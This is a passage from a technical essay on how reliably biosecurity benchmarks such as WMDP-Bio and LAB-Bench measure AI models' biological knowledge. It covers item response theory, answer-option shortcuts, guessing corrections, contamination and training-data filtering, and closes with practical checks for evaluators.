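Statisticians measure this with a quantity called information, which is how much a question helps to estimate θ. Without the guessing term, it is a²P(1 − P). When P is 0.5, P(1 − P) is 0.25, and when P is 0.99, it is about 0.01. So around 25 questions that a model answers correctly 99% of the time provide as much information about it as one question that it answers correctly half the time. Guessing reduces the information further, because a right answer might be luck. With four options, even a question of ideal difficulty provides about 40% less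 information than it would if nobody could guess.

### What the method shows about biology tests

Spagliardi and colleagues applied an item response theory model without a guessing term to WMDP-Bio. Most of the questions had low discrimination, and a small number accounted for most of the test's ability to separate the 29 models. Discrimination was spread more unevenly across questions in WMDP-Bio than in the other five safety tests in the study.

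The researchers then tried an adaptive test, which chooses each new question according to how the model has done so far. They checked it on ten models at a time, none of which had been used to estimate the questions' properties. After 78 of the 1,273 questions (6%), the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the full test, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 78 questions picked at random did nearly as well, at 0.86. Much of WMDP-Bio is therefore redundant for ranking a varied group of models, though this doesn't show that 78 questions could separate two top models whose scores are a point apart.

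Spagliardi and colleagues counted correct answers as unsafe, so a safety score of 95% on WMDP-Bio would mean a model got 95% of the questions wrong. They say the test is less prone to ceiling effects because no model had a safety score above 95%, but this has no bearing on whether models with a lot of knowledge get similar scores.

In a RAND study of August 2026, Ellison and colleagues also used item response theory, applying it to dual-use biology benchmarks more broadly. They wanted to know what benchmark results can reveal about which new capabilities AI has gained. They found most of the recent gains on harder tasks, which at least in theory matter for real-world risk. The method can show that a task is hard for models, but deciding whether it would also matter to an attacker takes a separate judgement.

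A total score can hide gains of this kind, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose every strong model gets the same 1,100 of WMDP-Bio's questions right and the other 173 are hard. A new model that doubles its success on the hard questions, from 20% to 40%, raises its total from 89.1% to 91.8%. This gain looks minor, and it is only slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference between the two scores.

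### How closely WMDP follows general reasoning

Ordinary item response theory rates each model on a single ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, allows for several, so it can show which ability a test mainly measures. Ai2 used results from 100 open models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions in total. Six benchmarks test reasoning and ten, including WMDP, test safety. Without using these labels, the software found two main abilities, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

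In Ai2's table, WMDP as a whole has a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. The correlation is negative because Ai2 counted refusing or failing to answer as success, so models that reasoned better tended to score lower. It is stronger than the correlations for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.81), and MATH, a set of competition problems (0.70), which are both meant to measure reasoning. WMDP's correlation with safety is only 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

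Squaring 0.89 gives 0.79, so general reasoning accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in WMDP scores among these models. Someone who already knows a model's general capability learns fairly little from its WMDP score. This helps explain why the scores rose early, as models of every kind were improving quickly.

The figure has limits, though. It covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, which makes up only about a third of the questions. The 100 models also varied widely in ability. Across such a range, test scores can closely follow general ability and still reveal a model with unusual knowledge for its level, such as one whose developer removed biology from the training text. WMDP was also one of the 16 benchmarks Ai2 used to define the abilities, and Ai2 says a different selection could have produced different abilities.

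Ai2's models also all came out by March 2025, before any Grok model in the WMDP-Bio score series. The correlation could well be lower among the strongest models of 2026. If they all score about 90%, little variation is left for reasoning to explain, and errors in the answer key and luck account for a larger share of it.

### Objections to using the method on AI models

Exam boards usually have thousands of candidates and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI evaluations usually have few models and many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating abilities and question properties across 18,000 simulated combinations of conditions, based on six widely used benchmarks. The older methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates for individual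 questions when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread.

This is a serious problem for the results on WMDP-Bio. Spagliardi and colleagues had answers from 29 models to 1,273 questions, and they used variational inference, one of the four methods that Jiang and colleagues tested. Models from the same developer may also share training text and tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the 29 models provide less information than 29 independent ones would. The general finding that a minority of questions accounts for most of the test's ability to tell models apart is probably safe, but removing a particular question because of its estimated discrimination would be rash.

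The estimates also depend on which models were tested, as Spagliardi and colleagues and Rivera and colleagues both warn. Every large model may now pass a question that separated small models in 2024, so researchers have to repeat the analysis with current models before using it to judge them.

Another objection, which *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out, is that two models with the same percentage of correct answers can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. A model gets a lower estimate for missing questions that separate strong models from weak ones well than for missing questions that barely separate them. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but it is harder to defend if a question that barely separates them covers something dangerous. Ai2 also found that plain averages were slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking models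 on questions held back from the analysis, although BenchMIRT was better at predicting individual answers, with 79% correct against 70%.

Item response theory also cannot recover differences that the questions never measured. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95% on another test in their study, a set of hostile prompts. Item response theory spread those 67 models over nearly five units of ability. But models that score 99.9% and 99.8% on a test of 1,000 prompts differ by only one answer, even though the distance between them on the ability scale may look large.

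## Testing whether answers can be found without the knowledge

The options in a multiple-choice question often contain clues to the right answer. In one experiment, three open models chose the right option on about half of WMDP-Bio's questions when shown only the answer options. A guessing term of 0.25 in item response theory doesn't account for such clues, because it assumes that a test-taker who doesn't know the answer picks at random.

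Part of a high score could therefore come from skill at taking tests. But a model might also answer correctly without seeing the question because it knows enough biology to recognise the only true statement among the four options. In that case, its score would still roughly reflect its knowledge of biology.

### How the options give answers away

Suppose an exam asks why leaves look green. The options are (A) they are full of water, (B) they absorb green light, (C) their chlorophyll absorbs mostly red and blue light and reflects more of the green, and (D) they are cold. Someone who has never studied plants can rule out D, and probably A. They might also notice that C is the longest and most detailed option. Question writers can easily make the right answer the longest, because they add qualifications to make it indisputable that the wrong answers don't need.

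An "all of the above" option can also give away the answer, because a test-taker who is sure that two of the other options are true can choose it without knowing anything about the third.

Education researchers call these tactics test-wiseness. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested a subtler one on university and school science questions. They always chose the option whose subject came up most in related Wikipedia passages, and never used the question. This beat chance by 0.9 to 9 percentage points, depending on the question set. However, students did not find questions with this cue noticeably easier, which suggests that they did not use it.

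In WMDP-Bio, the length of the options is a much stronger cue. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, October 2024) reported that the longest option is correct for 42% of the questions. *Deep Ignorance* puts the figure at 46%, perhaps because the two papers measured length differently. Someone who knew no biology and always picked the longest option would score 15 to 19 percentage points below the expert baseline of 61%.

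Farrell and colleagues also found that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct. The small model they tested, Google's gemma-2b-it, tended to choose "All of the above" whatever the other options were, even when the researchers put it first, with no options above it.

The cybersecurity part of WMDP seems to have similar problems. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 21 questions on which an attack raised a model's accuracy after unlearning. The longest option was right on 52% of them, compared with 14% of the seven other questions in the analysis. These samples are too small to settle much. One of the example questions has a different kind of giveaway. It asks what a software setting called "max_len" does, and the answer is that it sets a maximum length. Because the clue is in the question,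 a check that hides the question would miss it.

### Correcting a score for guessing

The usual correction deals only with blind guessing. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses at the rest, with k options per question. The expected score is K + (1 − K)/k, because one guess in k succeeds. Solving for K gives

K = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP-Bio, so correcting for guessing gives (0.816 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 75.5%. The expert baseline falls from 61% to 48%, and Zephyr-7B's score falls from 65.5% to 54%. With four options, the correction makes both the gaps between scores and their margins of error a third larger, so it can't separate two models whose raw scores are too close to tell apart.

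The formula's main weakness is that it treats each answer as either fully known or completely unknown. If GPT-4 could rule out two wrong options on every question it couldn't answer from knowledge, half of its guesses would be correct. A score of 81.6% would then require knowledge of only 63% of the answers.

A stricter check is to shuffle the options. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and a model that knows an answer should choose it in all of them. Farrell and colleagues used this check to test unlearning only on facts that the model clearly knew. Gemma-2b-it scored 44.0% with the options in their usual order, or 25% (about 320 questions) after correcting for guessing. It answered only 172 questions (13.5%) correctly in all 24 orders. Some of the difference may arise because one wrong answer in 24 is enough to fail a question.

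Farrell and colleagues then removed the question and repeated the test on those 172. The model still chose the right option in all 24 orders on 39 of them (23%), and in at least 20 orders on 72.

This result is surprising only if the model guessed afresh each time, and it may not have. A model that picks an option for its wording will pick it whatever order the options are in, and that option will be right one time in four by chance. To tell chance from useful cues, we would need to know how often the model picked the same wrong option just as consistently. The 172 questions are also a selected group, since a model that happens to tend towards the right option is more likely to pass the first check. The 23% figure therefore does not apply to all 1,273 questions.

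### The choices-only test

*Deep Ignorance* reports a choices-only test on all of WMDP-Bio. The researchers gave three open models the four options for each question but not the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Random guessing would give 25%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so luck can't explain these scores.

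Memory of the test is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, which was the highest among the three models. The researchers included Llama 3.3 because its training text reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public.

All three models correctly answered the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test. If their successes had been independent, they would all have been right on only about 179 (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). The overlap shows that some questions are much easier than others to answer from the options, and that these tend to be the same questions for all three models. It doesn't show why, since the models could all tend to pick long answers, or they could all have learned the same biology.

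The researchers classed the 405 questions as open to shortcuts and removed them. They called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. They then tested their own 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered text. This time they gave it the questions as well as the options.

| Questions | Number | Score of the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.79% |
| Removed as open to shortcuts | 405 | 73.33% |
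| WMDP-Bio Robust | 868 | 43.20% |

The smaller set is harder to answer from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three models got right from each model's total of correct answers leaves choices-only scores of 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining questions, not far above chance. These scores understate how easily the remaining questions can be answered this way, because the researchers used the same three models to decide which questions to remove. A model not used in the selection would probably score higher. The robust set still includes questions that one or two of the three models got right.

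### Why the 30-point gap is not all due to shortcuts

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the removed questions than on the remaining ones. *Deep Ignorance* treats this as confirmation that the original test contains many exploitable patterns. The length cue makes it very likely that some of the gap comes from such patterns, but there are two other explanations for the rest of the gap.

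A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may still be using its knowledge of biology. Suppose the options are (A) ribosomes store a cell's DNA, (B) mitochondria produce most of a cell's ATP, (C) chloroplasts are found in human muscle and (D) the cell membrane is made of starch. Anyone who remembers school biology can choose B without the question, because it is the only true statement. One of the removed questions printed in the paper is similar. It asks what a particular enzyme does in influenza viruses, and the right option is the only accurate description of the enzyme. That option is also the longest, so a correct choice could come from knowing the biology or from picking the longest option.

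A model may work out what the missing question was. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three general question sets. They read samples of the reasoning that some of the models wrote before answering. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues; one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns among the options or tried to guess the question.

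When models tried to guess the question and then chose the correct answer, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time on a set of school science questions and 77% of the time on a broader set of mostly college-level questions. When they chose a wrong answer, their guess matched 9% and 13% of the time, respectively. The models' written reasoning may not fully reflect how they reached their answers, but it passed the researchers' consistency checks, such as whether another model could predict the answer from it.

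Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this finding into a test. In their example, the options are plastic foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. BenchMarker has models answer from the options alone and write down a guess at the missing question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

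A choices-only score can greatly overstate how many questions have shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the answer choices alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts once the researchers excluded cases where the model had correctly inferred the question. The method isn't perfect, since the best AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 82% of the cases they checked. No one seems to have published a result of this kind for the 405 WMDP-Bio questions, so the share that are true shortcuts is unknown.

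The other explanation for the gap is that removing the questions that models got right also removes easy questions. If every biology student knows a fact, a model is likely to recognise it from the options alone and also to answer correctly when it sees the question. The unfiltered model would then do better on the removed questions even if they contained no cues.

The paper's experiment with filtered training text suggests that knowledge mattered. Models trained on text with much of the hazardous biology removed lost between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's above-chance marks on the 405 questions. A drop that large would be unlikely if the answers depended only on length and style. Shortcuts, knowledge and easy questions probably all contribute to the 30 points, but these results don't show how much each contributes.

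### How much of a frontier model's score could come from shortcuts

Removing the 405 questions would lower the score of a strong model, Llama 4 Maverick, by at most about six points, whereas the small unfiltered model lost almost ten. Maverick scored 86.4% in Meta's tests, which is about 1,100 correct answers. Even if it got all 405 removed questions right, it must have answered about 695 others correctly, or 80% of the robust set.

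That limit covers only questions that three particular models all answered from the options alone. A more pessimistic calculation replaces the 25% chance level in the correction for guessing with a choices-only score. The formula becomes (score − c) / (1 − c), where c is the share of questions that a model can answer from the options alone. It assumes that the model got all of those questions right and that they show no knowledge, so the result is its score on the remaining questions. The last column below uses Llama 3.3's choices-only score of 54.67% as c for every model.

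| Model | Reported score | Corrected for blind guessing | Corrected with a choices-only score of 54.67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 75% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 82% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 88% | 80% |

The last column is close to a worst case for GPT-4 and Grok 4.20, unless they can answer many more questions from the options alone than Llama 3.3 can. It is probably much too pessimistic for Zephyr-7B, a smaller and weaker model that would find fewer answers that way. The first two rows are also only approximate, because they come from the longer 2024 version of the test.

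Shortcuts could account for much of a weak model's score, and they may help to explain how a small model could pass the expert baseline in 2024. They are a poor explanation for scores near 90%, because a model that scores 91% has to answer most of the hard-to-guess questions correctly too.

Newer models might exploit the options more than Llama 3.3 does, because many of them reason at length before answering. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 question sets, with and without the options. Large models did much better when they could reason with the options in view than when they had to produce an answer themselves. Harder distractors did not reliably reduce this advantage.

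Raman and colleagues measured the advantage with this formula:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the model's accuracy with the options, and A_FT is its accuracy on the same questions when it has to write its own answer. A model that can answer 80% of four-option questions unaided is expected to score 85% with the options, since it would guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If it scores 90%, E is 0.05, or five more correct answers per hundred questions than unaided knowledge and blind guessing would produce.

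Those five answers may still reflect knowledge, because seeing the right option can help a model identify an answer it couldn't produce unaided, just as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. But the difference between recognising and recalling may matter for risk, because someone seeking help from a model doesn't have four options to show it.

Reasoning sometimes helps models answer from the options alone. In 2025 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, it significantly improved options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and question set, compared with 25 of 36 when models saw the complete questions. Longer reasoning added little. Some of the rise in WMDP-Bio scores since 2024 could come from better use of the options, since the open models in the first tests had no chance to reason. A developer would have to run the choices-only test on its own new model to find out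 how much.

Shortcuts also seem to matter less for rankings than for scores. When the BenchMarker researchers removed the questions with true shortcuts from 12 question sets, the order of the ten models they compared stayed the same. Removing questions with careless wording moved some models by up to two places. WMDP-Bio wasn't one of the 12 sets.

### Declining to answer in LAB-Bench

Because models can choose "Insufficient information" in LAB-Bench instead of guessing, accuracy and precision can lead to different conclusions.

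*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared PaperQA2, FutureHouse's system for searching the scientific literature, with people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. Both answered questions from LitQA2, the LAB-Bench subset about finding facts in research papers. The people had about a week, could use any online tools and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did.

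| | PaperQA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Share of questions attempted | 78% | about 92% |

PaperQA2 scored clearly higher than people on precision, but the difference in accuracy was well within the range of chance. A writer could truthfully call the system superhuman by citing precision, or merely equal to people by citing accuracy.

Formula scoring, an old method from human exams, combines the two. It subtracts a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a declined one:

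score = (right − wrong / (k − 1)) / total

A blind guess then gains nothing on average. When nobody declines, this scoring gives the same result as the correction for guessing. If each LitQA2 question had four options besides the one for declining, PaperQA2 would score about 62% and the people about 60%, which is again too close to tell them apart.

The option to decline works only if the scoring sometimes favors declining over guessing. If the test scores only accuracy, a model should never decline, because only an answered question can be marked correct.

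Letting models decline to answer also doesn't stop them from scoring above chance by ruling out unlikely distractors and guessing among the rest. Rodriques named this as one of LAB-Bench's two main limitations when he announced the test. In his view, the results on CloningScenarios show the importance of good distractors and of checking multiple-choice results by hand with open answers.

The other limitation is that the human baseline for the cloning questions may be too low for trained molecular biologists, because the participants often didn't think the questions were worth the time they took. A model that beats this baseline, as Grok 4.20 appeared to, may owe part of its lead to the participants' impatience rather than to greater knowledge.

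Results from open-answer versions don't yet show how much eliminating options contributes to LAB-Bench scores. Laurent and colleagues found that models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the original. But most of the tasks were new, and many also required a model to find a paper or read a file, so the drop doesn't measure how much the options helped. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports that a system that could search the web reached 70.3% accuracy and 76.2% precision on a version of LitQA2, one of the LAB-Bench subsets, without options. Scoring well on those questions evidently doesn't require a list of answers, at least for a system that can look things up.

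### How to run the checks on any question set

The first two steps need only the question file and access to a few models. If the results of both steps are close to chance, the options alone reveal little about the correct answers, and steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary.

1. **Score some simple rules.** Always choose the longest option, then always choose "all of the above" or "both" where they appear. Compare each result with chance on the same questions. The margin of error around a 25% chance level is about 2.4 points for 1,273 questions and 8 points for 108.
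2. **Hide the questions.** Give several models only the options, in shuffled order. Include the model whose score is in doubt, and at least one model whose training text ends before the test became public.
3. **Ask for the missing question.** Have each model write down what it thinks the question was, and ask a person to compare a sample with the originals. Count a shortcut only when the answer is right and the inferred question is wrong.
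4. **Compare questions of similar difficulty.** Score the model on the questions with shortcuts and on the others, using the complete questions. To avoid mistaking easy questions for flawed ones, match the two groups on how often a different model can answer them without options.
5. **Take away the right answer.** On a random quarter of four-option questions, replace the correct option with "No other option is correct". On the rest, replace a random distractor with the same words. A model that relies on finding the most plausible option will often choose a distractor when the right answer is missing.
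6. **Remove the options from a sample.** Leave out questions that make no sense without them, such as those that begin "Which of the following". In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers excluded 197 of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions for this kind of reason. Grade the written answers by hand and calculate E on the same sample.
7. **Publish the choices-only score beside the full score.** A model that scores 90% with the questions and 30% without them has shown much more than one that scores 90% and 70%.

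## Testing how much of the score reflects published literature

A model that does well even on questions without shortcuts has probably learned the answers from its training text. That text may have contained a copy of the test, which is called contamination, or only the published papers behind the questions, which is called literature overlap.

An experiment with petunias shows the difference. In 1990 researchers reported that giving the plants an extra copy of a gene for purple pigment had turned many of the flowers white or partly white. Suppose a quiz asks what colour the flowers were. A model that has seen the quiz and its answer key can answer correctly without knowing anything about petunias. A model that has read the 1990 paper, or a textbook that describes it, knows the result but may not understand why the colour disappeared. A model that has seen none of these and reasons from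 the gene's function would probably choose a darker purple and be wrong.

Contamination makes a score misleading even as a measure of factual knowledge, because the model might fail other questions on the same topic. When questions overlap with published literature, the score still measures how many facts the model remembers, but it is weak evidence that the model can reason with them. There is strong evidence of this overlap in WMDP-Bio. Contamination may have raised the scores of some newer models, but it can't explain the high scores of 2024.

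### How to detect each problem

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) write in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that the worst kind of contamination is training a model on a test's questions and then evaluating it on the same questions. They add that nobody knows how common this is, because it is hard to measure.

The simplest check is to search the training text for long runs of words from the test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. *WinoWhat* (2025), which reworded a test of common sense, points out that this method requires access to all the training text and can miss rephrased questions.

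Matching words is also a poor way to find overlap with published literature. It can work for PubMedQA, a medical test that quotes most of a paper's abstract in each question. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) removed every training document that shared 13 consecutive words with one of its questions. But a question like the one about petunias restates a finding in new words, so its source paper could pass the same filter and still supply the answer.

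Another method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A model that was not trained on a test should not consistently assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) applied this idea to five models and eight public tests and found no sign of widespread word-for-word copying. The method can raise false alarms. On one large test, the researchers excluded 14 of 57 files because the method flagged models they were using as uncontaminated controls.

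The most direct check is to compare a model's score on the public questions with its score on similar unpublished ones. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law with its own held-back questions, cites GSM1k, a private imitation of a public arithmetic test on which several families of models did up to 13 percent worse than on the original. The same check can also find little evidence that publication raised scores. For *GIM* (2026), a set of problems that combine several mental skills, researchers estimated each model's ability separately from the public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as stronger on the public questions.

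A gap between the two halves doesn't prove contamination, because the public half might be easier. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to 9.6 points. Its developers treat these gaps as a reason to investigate. If models trained before the test came out show the same gap, contamination isn't the cause, because they can't have seen either half.

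The writers drew the public and private questions from the same papers, so a model that has read those papers benefits equally on both, and comparing its two scores can't show how much it benefited. Testers can instead sort the questions by the date of the source paper and look for a drop in score after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. They can also train two models that differ only in whether their training text included the relevant literature. This is expensive, but researchers have done it for WMDP-Bio.

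### Where WMDP-Bio's questions came from

Li and colleagues based many of WMDP-Bio's questions on papers from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical research. They included these papers in a larger collection for other researchers to use in testing unlearning methods. According to *Deep Ignorance*, this collection contains 24,453 documents.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model may do as well on a multiple-choice question by memorising a biological concept as by understanding it. They added that memorised facts may be over-represented in the biology part, because many of its questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training text.

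Contamination is a weaker explanation for the high scores. GPT-4, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B existed before the public could download the questions, and all three scored well above chance when the test came out. The best reported scores have risen by only about nine points since then, and improvements in the models would account for at least some of the rise.

Contamination could matter more for a small model released after March 2024. If such a model scores far above others of its size, a tester should check whether its training data included the questions. WMDP-Bio has no private set of comparable questions for this check, since Li and colleagues withheld only questions that seemed too sensitive to publish. A tester could instead reword a sample of the published questions. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model had memorised the original wording.

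### Where LAB-Bench's questions came from

Skarlinski and colleagues describe how the experts who wrote LitQA2, the literature subset, tried to limit overlap from the start. They asked about obscure intermediate findings in very recent papers. The answer had to be in the body, not the abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. The researchers dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

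This protection has weakened, because papers that were very recent in 2024 may be in the training text of later models. But a fact that appears in only one paper is still harder to memorise than one that appears in hundreds. *WinoWhat* cites research showing that models memorise more when text is repeated more often, and that larger models memorise more than smaller ones.

ProtocolQA has a different kind of overlap, because its errors are planted in existing protocols. This is like changing the oven temperature in a cake recipe from 180 °C to 80 °C. A model might spot the error because it understands baking or because it remembers the original recipe, and the score doesn't show which.

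For the successor test, Laurent and colleagues hired experts to introduce the same kind of error into protocols from public sources and from their own work, some of it unpublished. Comparing a model's scores on the published and unpublished protocols would help show how much it relies on memory. The successor's database questions also cover more obscure entries than the original ones, so that a model is less likely to know the answer already.

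Of the subsets that developers use in their risk reports, SeqQA probably overlaps least with published literature. Its questions follow a template, such as asking how many pieces of DNA a particular cut will produce, and the sequence can be different each time. A model still needs to have learned the rules, but it can't answer by recalling a paper.

### What LAB-Bench's held-back questions have shown

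More than two years after releasing LAB-Bench, FutureHouse doesn't seem to have published a systematic comparison of models' scores on the public questions with their scores on the 490 it held back.

The most useful results so far are about AI agents, models that can use tools over several steps. In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) tested agents on the 49 held-back questions from LitQA2 and on newly released SeqQA questions. One agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could search a library of papers. When the researchers took its most common answer over repeated attempts, it got 89% of the LitQA2 questions right, compared with about 68% for people in the earlier study. The questions had not been on the public internet, so the agent is very unlikely to have memorised them.

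A model can therefore score high on LitQA2 without contamination. Contamination could still have raised other models' scores on the public questions. To check, a tester would need each model's results on both sets.

Narayanan and colleagues also deliberately trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 of the public SeqQA questions, which it answered using DNA-editing tools. The trained model did better on those questions than on the new ones, which the researchers took as a sign of some overfitting, meaning that part of what it had learned applied only to the questions it had practised on. But its score on the new questions still rose from about 1% before training to 89% with repeated attempts, so most of what it learned was a real skill.

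Even a proper comparison on LitQA2 could easily miss contamination that raised the public score by five or ten points. If a model scores around 80% on both the 199 public questions and the 49 private ones, the margin of error on the gap is about 12.5 points. Using all 490 private questions would reduce the margin to about four points, but they come from subsets so different that the average would be hard to interpret.

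Skarlinski and colleagues ran a related check on their search system, PaperQA2. After making most of their design choices, they wrote 101 new LitQA2 questions and found that the system's accuracy on them did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the first 147. This suggests that they hadn't tuned the system too closely to the original questions, but they probably couldn't have detected a difference of less than about 12 points.

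The held-back LitQA2 questions are also no longer private. Narayanan and colleagues posted their test questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so later models may have trained on them. FutureHouse had marked the public LitQA2 questions with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers find and remove a test from their training data. But other websites had already copied the public questions without the string, and Narayanan and colleagues thought it plausible that these questions had since entered models' training data.

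### Training models without the literature

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence of how much WMDP-Bio scores depend on published text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with most of the dual-use biology removed.

The filter's key terms came from another AI model, which listed them from the 24,453 documents in Li and colleagues' collection. The strong version of the filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so a lower score for a filtered model would not be due to less training.

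| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | Above-chance marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio (1,273) | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| WMDP-Bio Robust (868) | 43.20% | 34.68% | 47% |

The robust set leaves out the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. Both drops are well outside the margin of error. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, so the filter had not made them worse at everything.

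Almost half of the unfiltered model's above-chance marks therefore depended on text about these topics. The experiment can't show how much of this depended on the papers the questions were based on, because the filter also removed other papers, and presumably textbook chapters and web pages, that used the same terms.

The strongly filtered model still scored 15 points above chance on the full test. General biology that passed the filter may account for some of this, but shortcuts probably explain much of it. Always choosing the longest option would have scored higher than this model did. The researchers also tried a format that presents each option separately and takes the one the model rates most probable as its answer. On the 1,076 questions that suited this format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The format is harder for any model, so the result doesn't prove that the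 filtered models knew nothing about the topics.

The researchers then tested whether the models could use information they had not learned in training. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers in Li and colleagues' collection. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A low WMDP-Bio score is therefore less reassuring for a model with web access, because a search might supply the missing facts.

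These were small models, and the researchers stopped training soon after the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. That is below the expert baseline of 61% and far below the 90% or so that the strongest models score. The effect could be smaller in a frontier model if it can work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, or larger because bigger models memorise more. These results therefore don't show that 46% of Grok 4.20's above-chance marks depend on the same literature.

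### Whether overlap is a flaw

One could object that the test should measure literature overlap. If published papers contain the facts that would help an attacker, then a model that has memorised those papers has the relevant knowledge, whether it read the facts or worked them out. This is clearly right for research on unlearning, because that research aims to find out whether particular knowledge is still in the model.

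The objection is weaker when the question is how much a model adds to the risk. Suppose a model and a person with a search engine both score 90% on a quiz about well-known plant experiments. The model has learned a lot, but on these questions it gives that person nothing new except perhaps speed. Li and colleagues acknowledged that two of WMDP-Bio's topics, reverse genetics and expanding access, consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar point about models that need a search tool to find hazardous information, since people could use the tool themselves.

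A model may still be much more useful than a search engine. It can explain a paper in plain language, combine facts from several sources or suggest something that the user wouldn't have thought to search for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. WMDP-Bio doesn't compare people with and without a model, so a model that scores 90% could add a great deal to what a user can do with the internet alone, or almost nothing.

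### Using newer papers and questions that are hard to search

Li and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to write questions from papers published after a model's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorised them. This works only if the findings are new. *SoftGene* (2026), which presents a system for describing what groups of genes do, used late-2025 releases of two gene databases to test a model with an earlier cutoff. The paper noted that many entries were older than the releases, so the model might have seen them elsewhere.

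New findings can also make bad questions. In 1989 nobody could have memorised the result of the petunia experiment, but a model that reasoned sensibly from the gene's function would have got it wrong. A fair question needs a new result that a specialist could predict from established principles. If the result can't be predicted, the test-taker has to be allowed to search for the paper, as in LitQA2, and the test then measures how well a system finds information. Both kinds of question go out of date once a developer trains a model on newer text, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

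The second remedy is to write questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, tried its questions on skilled people from other fields who had full use of the web. If they still did badly on a question, it probably required expertise. The answer may still be in the literature, but finding it takes more than a simple search.

The same check would make an existing WMDP-Bio score easier to interpret. A tester could ask a few biologists from unrelated fields to answer 100 randomly chosen questions with a search engine but no AI tools. The tester would have to turn off the AI-written answers that search engines now often place above their results. If the biologists scored 85%, a model's 90% would show little knowledge beyond what a search provides. If they scored 50%, the model would at least know many things that are hard to look up.

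## Judging what was lost by leaving dangerous material out

WMDP-Bio's writers could only ask about biology that was safe to publish, and most of that is already in papers and textbooks. This may be part of why models did so well on the test from the start, but there is good evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. Models scored much lower on WMDP's chemistry questions, although those went through the same safety review. Two models also did about as well on the biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld as on the ones they published.

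The test was also meant to check whether researchers had removed knowledge from a model. This check works better when models start with high scores.

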